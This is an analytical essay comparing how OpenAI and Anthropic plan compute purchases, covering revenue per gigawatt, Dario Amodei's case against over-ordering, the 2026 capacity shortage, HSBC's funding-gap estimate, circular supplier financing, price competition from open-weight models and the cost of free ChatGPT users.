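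Anthropic's sudden growth in early 2026 is a useful test of whether revenue tracks compute. In its April memo, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026. Kim reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. To keep revenue per gigawatt constant, Anthropic would have needed about 4.7 gigawatts by April, more than OpenAI expected it to have by the end of the year. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose only from just over $20 billion to about $24 billion, although it had started the year with about a third more compute. The two companies count some sales differently, so their revenue levels are difficult to compare, but that can hardly explain why Anthropic's revenue more than tripled while OpenAI's grew by less than a fifth.

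OpenAI responded that a lack of compute would soon limit Anthropic's growth. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep", according to the newsletter savvymonk, and said customers were already noticing limits and less reliable service. Kim, who sides with OpenAI, wrote that Claude often became unusable. The shortage was probably real, but it did not stop Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or roughly $68 billion annualised. Anthropic may have found more compute than OpenAI expected, in which case its growth would be consistent with the view that compute matters. But revenue clearly also depends on what a company sells and to whom.

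OpenAI's own growth picked up later in the year. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion in September and that it expected $70 billion by year-end. OpenAI had added compute by then, but it had also released better models, so this growth does not show whether the added compute raised revenue.

OpenAI's pricing is some evidence against a general shortage of compute. A company that cannot serve everyone usually charges more, but in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. Friar linked the cut to falling costs, but the largest saving she gave was a 20% reduction in the cost of serving models. OpenAI probably had spare capacity for Luna or wanted to win customers from cheaper competitors, though it may still have lacked compute for its most advanced models.

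The best evidence for OpenAI's case is that in 2025 it limited customers' use, delayed features and paid extra for capacity at short notice, and its revenue still slightly beat its forecast. A company with idle chips does not usually limit use or pay extra for capacity, so compute was a real limit on OpenAI at times, and more of it would probably have brought in more revenue. But this conclusion is much weaker than Altman's claim that twice the compute would have meant twice the revenue, and the 2025 evidence is little help in predicting whether customers will want 30 gigawatts in 2030.

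Better evidence would show how much of its compute OpenAI is using and how sales change when a new data centre opens. In her July post, Friar said her key questions included how OpenAI uses its existing capacity and how long new capacity takes to become productive, but she published no figures for either.

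## Anthropic's case for matching computing power to demand

Dario Amodei worries more about having too much compute than too little, the reverse of OpenAI's executives. He argues that ordering too little loses a company sales but ordering too much can bankrupt it, so Anthropic should order less than it would need if everything went well. Amodei made this case at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, and in more detail in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 13 February 2026, a week before CNBC reported OpenAI's new forecast. Anthropic announced a funding round that February, which also gave him a reason to sound careful.

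### Ordering before the revenue is known

Because a data centre takes one or two years to build, Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it wanted in 2027, without knowing what its revenue would be by then. Revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching an annualised $8 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei told the summit he did not know whether revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. He calls this range the "cone of uncertainty".

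In the February interview, Amodei described a best case in which Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion, reaching $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. The order would also ruin the company if the growth came a year late or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

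The $800 billion version exaggerates the danger because it assumes Anthropic spends all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei assumes that $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, with half of the compute going to training. At that ratio, $1 trillion of revenue requires about $667 billion of compute, which $800 billion of revenue would still cover. The other two versions are much more convincing. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion with fivefold growth or $100 billion with a one-year delay, and in either case Anthropic would be hundreds of billions of dollars a year short.

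Patel thought this caution contradicted Amodei's other predictions. Amodei expects AI to match a "country of geniuses in a data center", probably within one to three years, and such a system should be worth trillions of dollars. Patel asked why someone who believed that would not buy all the compute he could get. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would adopt it, so a company could be right about AI and still go bankrupt because it ordered compute too early. Trillions in revenue might follow one, two or conceivably five years after the technology arrives. A drug that AI discovers in a day, for example, still has to be manufactured and approved by regulators.

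Amodei also thinks that extra training brings diminishing returns. Like Altman, he assumes that a model's ability grows with the logarithm of the compute behind it. If a company already spends $50 billion a year on training, he said, another $20 billion would make the next model only slightly better, and the money might be more useful for serving customers or hiring engineers. Altman draws the opposite conclusion because he assumes that the value of intelligence rises faster than its cost.

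At the summit, Amodei said Anthropic wanted to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario". He presumably meant that it should be able to pay its bills even if demand were lower than in 90% of the scenarios it considers possible. That still leaves a one-in-ten chance of even lower demand, which is not especially cautious when the risk is bankruptcy, though savings or new funding could cover the shortfall in some of those cases.

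### One order, three outcomes

Suppose an AI company orders $10 billion of compute for next year and cannot cancel the order. It reserves at least $4 billion of that for training. Every $1 of compute that serves customers brings in $3 of revenue, which is Amodei's ratio. Staff and other costs come to $3 billion. All the figures are invented.

| $ billion | Weak demand | Expected demand | Strong demand |
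|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What customers want to buy | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| Compute needed to serve them all | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Compute serving customers | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Compute left for training | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Revenue | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Compute bill | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Staff and other costs | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Operating profit or loss** | **−7** | **+2** | **+5** |
| Sales turned away | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| *Profit or loss with a $16 billion order* | *−13* | *−4* | *+5* |

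The company pays the same compute bill regardless of demand. When demand is weak, it has plenty of compute for training but loses $7 billion. It earns its largest profit when demand is strong, even though it turns away a quarter of its potential sales.

The last row shows what would have happened if the company had ordered enough compute to meet strong demand while still using half of it for training. It would have earned the same $5 billion in the strong case, because the extra compute would have cost as much as the extra sales brought in. In the weak case it would have lost $13 billion. With $10 billion in the bank, it could survive weak demand after the smaller order but not after the larger one. A multiyear contract makes this worse, because the company owes the same amount again the next year.

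In the strong case, the larger order lets the company keep all its customers and gives it twice as much compute for training, which should lead to a better model the following year. OpenAI's argument for ordering early depends on such later benefits, which a company gets only if it stays solvent.

Amodei's argument depends almost entirely on that risk of bankruptcy. His ratio implies a gross margin of 67%. At that margin, a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus of the same size, so a company that could survive any loss should lean towards ordering too much. Amodei says that Anthropic's focus on businesses gives it better margins than consumer companies have. Better margins make a shortage more expensive, so without the risk of bankruptcy, Anthropic would have had more reason than OpenAI to order extra computing power.

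### What a profit means

Amodei told Patel that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand" and that losses happen when a company overestimates it. He rejects the usual picture of a company investing for years and then becoming profitable for good. He said Anthropic might make a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and a wrong guess about the following year could change the result completely. He described the 2028 date as "our attempt to do the best we can with investors". The forecast is therefore more an estimate of how demand will compare with orders for computing power, which Anthropic had mostly not yet placed, than a plan to start making money in 2028.

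But a company can make a profit without underestimating demand. The hypothetical company does so when demand is exactly as expected, and Amodei says that a company that always predicted demand correctly would be profitable every year. If a company had customers it could not serve or had to cut training, those would be signs that it had ordered too little computing power.

In his example, the gross margin is 67%, so a third of the compute brings in enough revenue to pay for all of it, and training can take up to two-thirds. More generally, a company's revenue covers its compute bill if training takes a smaller share of its compute than its gross margin. In the January forecast, Anthropic planned to use 63% of its 2026 compute spending for training. If the rest all went on serving customers, its gross margin would be about 61%, and its revenue would fall slightly short of its compute bill.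 In OpenAI's February forecast, training takes 66% of compute spending over five years and the gross margin is about 67% on the same assumption, so revenue would slightly exceed the compute bill. Neither plan left enough to pay the staff. Anthropic's figures cover only one year, but on this measure it was not planning to be much thriftier than OpenAI.

Amodei's second explanation for the industry's losses, which has little to do with wrong guesses, is that each new model costs far more to train than the last. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year might bring in $4 billion this year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. If the company also spends $10 billion this year training the next model, it loses $7 billion overall. On this account, the losses continue until training costs stop multiplying, which Amodei expects to happen eventually because they cannot outgrow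 the whole economy. Patel objected that a company that stopped training would profit for about two months before rivals overtook it. Amodei agreed that such a company would fall behind, so a profit on each model helps investors only once training costs level off.

### Business customers, no video and several kinds of chip

By February 2026, Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, which also fit this approach. Amodei called their spending "less fickle" than consumers'. Business spending may be steadier, but the contracts do not guarantee it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic still has to pay for its compute.

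Anthropic also stayed out of image and video generation, which are expensive to develop. Chang's *Anthropic aims for profitability by 2028*, citing documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, describes this choice as one way Anthropic kept its costs in line with its revenue. OpenAI later moved in the same direction, announcing in spring 2026 that it would close its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

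Anthropic's most unusual choice was to use chips from several suppliers. In October 2025 Anthropic said it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Software written for one kind of chip must be adapted to run on another, so Anthropic had to build its own tools to translate its programs for each kind and to decide which chips should do which work. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises an interview in which finance chief Krishna Rao says Anthropic can now use the three kinds interchangeably. This took years, and Rao recalls people calling the company crazy when it started on an early Google chip, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

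Interchangeable chips make a wrong order less costly. Anthropic can buy from whichever supplier has capacity, and can move chips from training to serving customers when demand jumps. It can also run each task on the chip that does it most cheaply. Staff meet daily to divide the compute between developing models, internal use and customers, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026).

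Relying on several chip suppliers has drawbacks. According to Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*, former Anthropic executive Todd Underwood said that each kind of chip has its own problems when a model goes into service. The suppliers are also competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites a warning in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own need for compute first. They would be most likely to do so in a general shortage, when Anthropic would need them most. Having several suppliers therefore protects Anthropic better against trouble at one of them than against a general shortage.

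Anthropic was cautious only compared with OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The project was more than five times that revenue, and lenders provided much of the money before revenue jumped in 2026. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was about 70 times its annualised revenue, although it covered all of OpenAI's plans over a longer period. Amodei said at the summit that some companies were "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks. He told Patel that he objected to companies that had not calculated their risks, and that Anthropic itself was buying "a hell of a lot" of computing power. Since February, Anthropic has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars more.

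### The price of too little capacity

Demand in early 2026 was far higher than Anthropic had prepared for. In May, VentureBeat quoted Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year and "saw 80x". He gave this as the reason it had "had difficulties with compute". The 80-fold figure is the first quarter's growth extended over a full year, so revenue roughly tripled in three months. At the planned rate, annualised revenue would have risen from $9 billion to about $16 billion by the end of March, but it passed $30 billion in early April.

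Anthropic had probably not ordered enough computing power for tenfold growth. In February, Amodei told Patel that its orders would not cover "the full 10x a year". The January forecast, reported by The Information, was for sales only to quadruple in 2026, to as much as $18 billion. With steady growth, that would put annualised revenue at a little over $30 billion in December, a level Anthropic reached about eight months early.

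Customers noticed the shortage. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. That is about 23 hours of failures, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept failing. Anthropic also tightened its usage limits at busy hours, and OpenAI responded by promising to double its own, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

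The quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also fell for about a month, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company denied deliberately weakening its models and blamed three changes it had made: a bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning, an instruction that kept its messages too short, and a reduction in how much it reasoned by default, which Anthropic said was meant to make it faster. The first two look like ordinary mistakes, but the third is weak evidence of a compute shortage, because less reasoning also uses less compute.

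Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March that Amodei's caution had left Anthropic with far less compute than OpenAI would have by the end of the year. He said Anthropic would have to turn to lower-quality suppliers it had previously avoided.

In April, Anthropic wrote that growth at this pace put "an inevitable strain" on its infrastructure, and that consumer growth in particular had made the service worse for free users and subscribers. It pointed to a new agreement with Amazon that would add nearly a gigawatt of compute by the end of 2026. It also told Nolan that the whole industry was short of compute. But the API failures show that the problem also affected businesses and developers, the customers Anthropic most depends on.

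The claim about the industry is largely true. OpenAI had ordered computing power much more aggressively, yet Friar told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for more and that OpenAI was shelving projects for lack of it. Runtime notes that ChatGPT also had reliability problems. Ordering more would probably have helped Anthropic, but OpenAI's experience suggests it would not have ended the shortage.

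Anthropic's priorities also caused part of the shortage. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Moving a tenth of the research compute to customers would have increased the capacity for serving them by about 40%. Amodei says that unexpectedly strong demand leaves less compute for research, but Anthropic seems to have let customers bear much of the shortage. It may have had good reason to, since research produces the next model. Even so, some of the outages and limits resulted from its choice to keep compute for research, and it could have avoided them without ordering more.

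Buying late was possible, though expensive. The Decoder reports that renting one of Nvidia's newest chips for an hour cost $4.08 in April, 48% more than two months earlier. A company that normally earns $3 for each dollar of compute would still make a good profit at that price, but the same increase would have wiped out almost all of OpenAI's 2025 margin of 33%. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the deal would give Anthropic 300 megawatts within a month, about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had in 2025. But Anthropic could rent it only because SpaceX was willing to give up an entire data centre, so a company that orders cautiously depends partly on others having ordered too much.

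The revenue lost to the shortage is hard to estimate because sales tripled in the months when the service was at its worst, and Anthropic has not said how many customers left. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition and to Claude models that people disliked. At the same pace, fourth-quarter revenue would reach an annual rate of nearly $100 billion, close to the tenfold growth for which Amodei had declined to order compute. He could not have known that in February, so it does not prove that he was wrong to be careful, but customers would probably have paid for much of the compute he did not order.

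## The case that neither forecast can be relied on

Altman and Amodei disagree about how much compute to order, but both assume that selling AI will eventually pay for building it. Outsiders have questioned that assumption. Researchers at Epoch AI doubt that a model lasts long enough to repay its cost, and analysts at the bank HSBC calculated that OpenAI was about $200 billion short of the money it needed. Central banks worry about suppliers that finance their own customers, and others expect cheap rival models to lower prices. Few of these critics reject the forecasts outright, and Epoch's researchers think it "very possible" that AI companies will become profitable.

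### Whether a model pays for itself

Both chief executives have suggested that each model earns more than it cost to develop, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), written for Epoch AI. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. They estimated the costs from press reports, staff numbers and visa filings.

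| GPT-5 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Revenue, August to December 2025 | 6 |
| Inference, including free users | −4 |
| **Gross profit** | **2** |
| Staff who run the service | −1 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Left before development costs** | **about 0** |
| Research and development, April to August 2025 | −5 |

The gross margin comes to about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. The bottom row is the hardest to estimate, because there is no obvious way to divide research spending between models. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent between the releases of o3, its previous major model, and GPT-5, which was about 35% of the year's $15 billion. That leaves out earlier work that went into GPT-5 but includes work that will help later models.

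On these figures, GPT-5 earned about 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar spent developing it. At $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months as OpenAI's main model to recover the $5 billion. It was the main model for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

Amodei made a different argument to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in a conversation that Dubach quotes at length in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million the following year. Each new model costs ten times as much as the last and also earns back twice its cost. Amodei leaves out inference for simplicity. The last two columns each extend the example by a year, the first with training costs levelling off and the second with another tenfold increase.

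| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, level | 2026, tenfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue from last year's model | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Training the next model | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −100,000 |
| **Company's profit or loss** | **−100** | **−800** | **−8,000** | **+10,000** | **−80,000** |

Every model in the table makes money, but the company's loss grows each year until training costs stop rising. The company then earns enough in one year of flat training costs to cover all its earlier losses, which total $8.9 billion.

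The company makes a profit in any year when the previous year's model returns more per dollar of training than the factor by which training costs grow. Here the return is 2 and the factor is 10, so the company loses $8 for every dollar it spent on training the year before. In the version Amodei gave Patel, the return after inference is 3, so the loss is $7. Once training costs level off, the factor is 1 and any return above 1 produces a profit. But GPT-5's return was about 0.4, and if that is typical, OpenAI would still lose money after its training costs stopped growing.

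Part of the disagreement is about which costs to include. Amodei's example covers only training, whereas Epoch's $5 billion also covers researchers' pay, data and failed experiments. Compute made up $8.3 billion of the $15 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and about $2.9 billion of GPT-5's share, which is still more than the $2 billion of gross profit. However, nearly half of the inference spending went on free users, and without them GPT-5's gross profit would have been almost $4 billion. So the executives' claim is true of GPT-5 only if you exclude both free users and researchers' pay. OpenAI needs its researchers and counts on free users becoming customers later, so Epoch's calculation is the better guide to its finances.

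A model that stays in use longer has more time to recover its development costs. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2, the successor released in December, gross profit rose to about $4 billion by early March 2026, against development costs of more than $7 billion. At $700 million a month, recovering the remainder would take at least another four months. They also point out that a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and that Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. However, Uber did not have to replace its main product every few months.

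Amodei's argument also depends on customers paying ten times as much for a model that cost ten times as much to train. He acknowledges that models might stop improving, in which case a company would get nothing for the large sum it spent on its last model. In the table, the company would lose most or all of the $10 billion spent in 2025.

This objection is much stronger against OpenAI. In December 2025 Anthropic expected a gross margin of around 40%, not far above OpenAI's, but its finances soon improved. In the first half of 2026, sales of its existing models covered the compute used both to serve customers and to develop new models, even though research spending was growing. That is a stricter test than the one GPT-5 failed. However, demand far exceeded expectations in those six months, so they may not be typical.

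### HSBC's funding gap

HSBC's analysts, led by Nicolas Cote-Colisson, started from OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI signed a series of computing deals in autumn 2025 without raising new capital, and was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025). HSBC put the cost of cloud and AI infrastructure at $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030. Data-centre rent accounted for about $620 billion of that, investingLive (2025) reports. Even after counting OpenAI's existing cash and credit, HSBC found a shortfall of $207 billion.

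HSBC expected OpenAI's revenue to be more than $213 billion in 2030, slightly above the $200 billion OpenAI itself forecast at the time, so the gap probably came mostly from higher costs.

The calculation is hard to check. Techzine lists $282 billion of free cash flow and $67.5 billion from other sources. Subtracting these from the $792 billion would leave a gap of about $442 billion, but HSBC may already have deducted part of the compute bill from the cash-flow figure.

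OpenAI's later forecasts make HSBC's total look reasonable. After spending the cash it held at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed to raise roughly another $67 billion under its autumn 2025 forecast, $178 billion under the February one and $238 billion under the July one. In about eight months, OpenAI's estimate rose from a third of HSBC's to slightly above it.

But a funding gap is weak evidence that OpenAI will fail to raise the money. In March 2026, four months after HSBC published its estimate, OpenAI raised $122 billion, which would fill more than half of the gap. According to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*, HSBC's analysts said they did not know how far OpenAI could adjust its commitments to match demand, and that new capital, borrowing or higher revenue would help. OpenAI's five-year revenue forecast has since risen by more than the gap,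 but its planned spending has risen by even more.

HSBC's estimate covers only OpenAI. Such a gap is a more immediate problem for OpenAI, which burns cash, than for Anthropic, whose operations brought in cash in 2026. But Anthropic has since signed very large contracts of its own, so it could face a similar gap if its growth stalled.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic are also among their largest investors. As the European Central Bank (ECB) argued in November 2026, circular deals like Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI lead investors to expect more revenue from both the chipmaker and its customer, although the chipmaker's own money created part of the demand. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic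 demand hard to gauge".

Anthropic's prospectus and its partners' filings indicate the scale of their financial ties. Amazon values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic has also promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, another investor. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, report higher profits when Anthropic's value rises.

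If Anthropic's sales fell far short of its forecast, Amazon could lose orders and have to write down its stake at the same time. Amazon would then be less willing to invest more, just when Anthropic needed the money. Google could withhold money more directly, because it can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

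Borrowing is already expensive for Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent through the $42 billion of notes in Rijo's title. Their 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, and a debt on those terms grows by more than half in five years. Anthropic has also offered the investment firm Blackstone a return of more than 10% to help finance $60 billion of Google chips (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). Bonds for a Meta data centre in Louisiana yielded 6.58% in 2025. Interest rates have risen since then, but lenders probably also see Anthropic as a riskier borrower than Meta.

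The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments are promised payments that accounting rules do not yet treat as debt, such as rent for a data centre still under construction. The ECB's estimate is also more than $4 trillion, but it excludes ordinary debt and covers a different group of companies, including Anthropic. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count many commitments twice.

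The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. If either OpenAI or Anthropic fell far short of its forecast, the other could therefore find it harder to raise money. This makes the two forecasts less independent than they look, which weakens the case for expecting at least one of the companies to succeed. Some lenders are already nervous. Notes due in 2031 from CoreWeave, a data-centre company in which Nvidia has a stake, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026).

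OpenAI and Anthropic, however, earn most of their revenue from customers outside this circle, so supplier financing probably distorts their suppliers' sales more than their own. A supplier that owns part of a customer also has a reason to renegotiate a contract instead of pushing the customer into bankruptcy. When companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets. The ECB says a fall in AI-related assets would do little direct damage to euro-area banks, though they could suffer through their links with other financial firms. But a missed payment by OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much harsher test than a bad week for shares.

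Both companies depend on this financing, but a shortage would probably hurt OpenAI first because it is still burning cash. Anthropic can cover more of its costs from sales, but Amazon and Google provide both its compute and much of its funding, so it could lose both if either company ran into trouble.

### Cheaper models and price cuts

The ECB also warned that competition from cheaper AI models could undermine the earnings investors expect, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The cheapest are often open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that one of them, Qwen 3.5-35B, matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests and costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), against $3.00 for Claude. It also cites an Epoch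 AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls about 50-fold a year.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the threat. A model can match another on selected tests and still be worse at the work customers need. The 50-fold fall also applies to a fixed level of ability, while many customers keep moving to better models. Even so, a company has only a short time to charge a high price for each advance. Dubach argues that if open-weight models catch up with a $10 billion model within six months, that model may never earn twice its cost.

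Price cuts hurt profit more than they hurt revenue. A company with a gross margin of 67% charges $3 for something that costs it $1 to provide. If competition halves the price, gross profit falls from $2 to 50 cents, and the company has to sell four times as much to earn the same amount. If its costs halve too, selling twice as much is enough. Falling prices are therefore compatible with both forecasts only if costs also fall quickly or usage grows enormously.

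Amodei does not expect competition to push margins to zero. He told Patel that AI will probably have three or four main companies, like cloud computing, because entering the business takes so much money and skill. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He compared the industry to a Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which a few firms each choose how much to supply and the market sets the price. In the simplest version, a monopolist's price is halfway between its cost and the most any buyer would pay. With three firms, the price is a quarter of the way up from cost, and with ten it is one-eleventh of the way. Patel objected that the industry already had three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei attributed this to the rising cost of training.

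The Cournot model fits an industry in which companies order compute in advance and then sell all of it, but it fits much less well if they have capacity to spare. Even two firms with idle chips and similar products can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving customers. Amodei's margins are therefore most at risk if the industry has ordered too much compute. Open-weight models weaken his argument further, because a company can sell access to one without having paid to train it. Patel also pointed out that new research methods spread unusually fast in AI. Amodei accepted that barriers to entry might disappear if AI could build new models by itself, but he expects that to be far off.

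Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts instead that prices will rise once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because investors will demand higher margins. Amazon likewise eventually had to charge enough to make a profit after years of low prices. Prices may rise for the best models, which have few substitutes, but this seems less likely for the rest, given how steeply OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna.

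Anthropic looks more exposed to a price war, because developers who pay by use can often switch models easily. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so they have no reason to leave for a lower price. But OpenAI's thinner gross margin in 2025 left it less room to cut prices, and cheap models also make it easier for rivals to offer free chatbots. Anthropic's customers have not cared much about price so far, since its sales surged in early 2026 even though far cheaper models were already available.

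## Revenue from consumers and from businesses

Anthropic's focus on businesses and OpenAI's on consumers was a real difference in early 2026, but it explains less of the two-year gap than many people think. Nearly every business customer pays, and many pay more as they use more, while the great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Parekh's March 2026 newsletter post *AI* attributes Anthropic's better cash-flow forecast to its focus on businesses, and quotes a report by The Information that bankers expected stock-market investors to prefer that focus.

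### The customers in early 2026

The Information's figures for 2025 give this split. The last row is what remains after subtracting business sales.

| 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| From businesses | $5.2 billion (40%) | $3.9 billion (86%) |
| The rest | $7.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI sold more to businesses than Anthropic did, and also had a large consumer business. The split between business and consumer revenue is rough, because the $3.9 billion counted as Anthropic's business revenue is its pay-per-use sales. Some of those sales are to individual programmers, and some Claude subscribers are companies. That may be why other estimates put Anthropic's business share closer to 80%.

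Much of Anthropic's revenue came from programming. Its own tool, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch in 2025 and passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). The $2.5 billion was about 18% of the company's total at the time. Other firms' programming tools also run on Claude. Microsoft was on track to spend $500 million a year, partly for its GitHub Copilot, and the coding companies Cursor and Cognition were also large customers.

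At least nine Anthropic customers, including Microsoft at $500 million, were each spending more than $100 million a year. Together they accounted for at least $1.3 billion, about a seventh of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Several of them sell tools that compete with Claude Code, which gives them a reason to look for another supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic's customers paid reliably, but the company depended heavily on a few of them and on one kind of work.

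### What a free user costs

OpenAI's 33% gross margin in 2025 means it spent about $8.8 billion serving users. Epoch AI estimates that nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending went on free users, which would be roughly $4 billion. About 95% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users paid nothing, so each free user cost a little under $5 a year. The real figure was probably slightly higher, because OpenAI had fewer users earlier in the year.

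OpenAI had about 17 free users for every paying consumer. Even at five dollars each, serving the free users cost about half of the $7.9 billion that OpenAI earned from consumers in 2025.

Free users cost Anthropic far less than they cost OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *Is it difficult to make money with AI?* (2026) reports that counting them would have lowered Anthropic's expected 2025 gross margin only from 40% to about 38%. That puts their cost at around $90 million, or 2% of Anthropic's revenue, compared with about 30% of revenue for OpenAI. Without free users, OpenAI's gross margin would have been about 63%, well above Anthropic's. The companies may define the margin differently, and OpenAI's figure includes its business sales, but the difference is large enough to suggest that OpenAI's paying consumers were profitable to serve and that the free service was the expensive part of its consumer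 business.

OpenAI plans to recover this cost mainly through advertising and shopping commissions. In autumn 2025, it forecast that free users would bring in about $110 billion between 2026 and 2030, at a gross margin of 80% to 85%, similar to that of Meta's advertising business, The Decoder reports. Annualised revenue from ChatGPT advertising reached $1 billion in August 2026, six months after the ads launched, and $2 billion before the holiday season. It reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

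The table divides these amounts by 865 million free users. OpenAI has probably gained users since February, so the advertising figures are slightly too high.

| Per free user | $ a year |
|---|---:|
| Cost of serving, 2025 | about 5 |
| Advertising at the August rate | 1.15 |
| Advertising at the rate before the holidays | 2.30 |
| Advertising at the rate after Cyber Monday | 3.50 |
| Revenue planned for 2026 | 2 |
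| Revenue planned for 2030 | 15 |

In August, advertising covered less than a quarter of the cost of serving free users. By December it covered as much as 70%, but that share came from the busiest shopping days of the year and will probably fall in January.

OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue has passed the $2 per user it planned for 2026, but its advertising revenue for the full year will be below that. If the annualized rate rose steadily between the published figures and stayed at $3 billion throughout December, advertising would bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026, or roughly $1 per free user. That is about half the planned amount, though shopping commissions could make up the difference.

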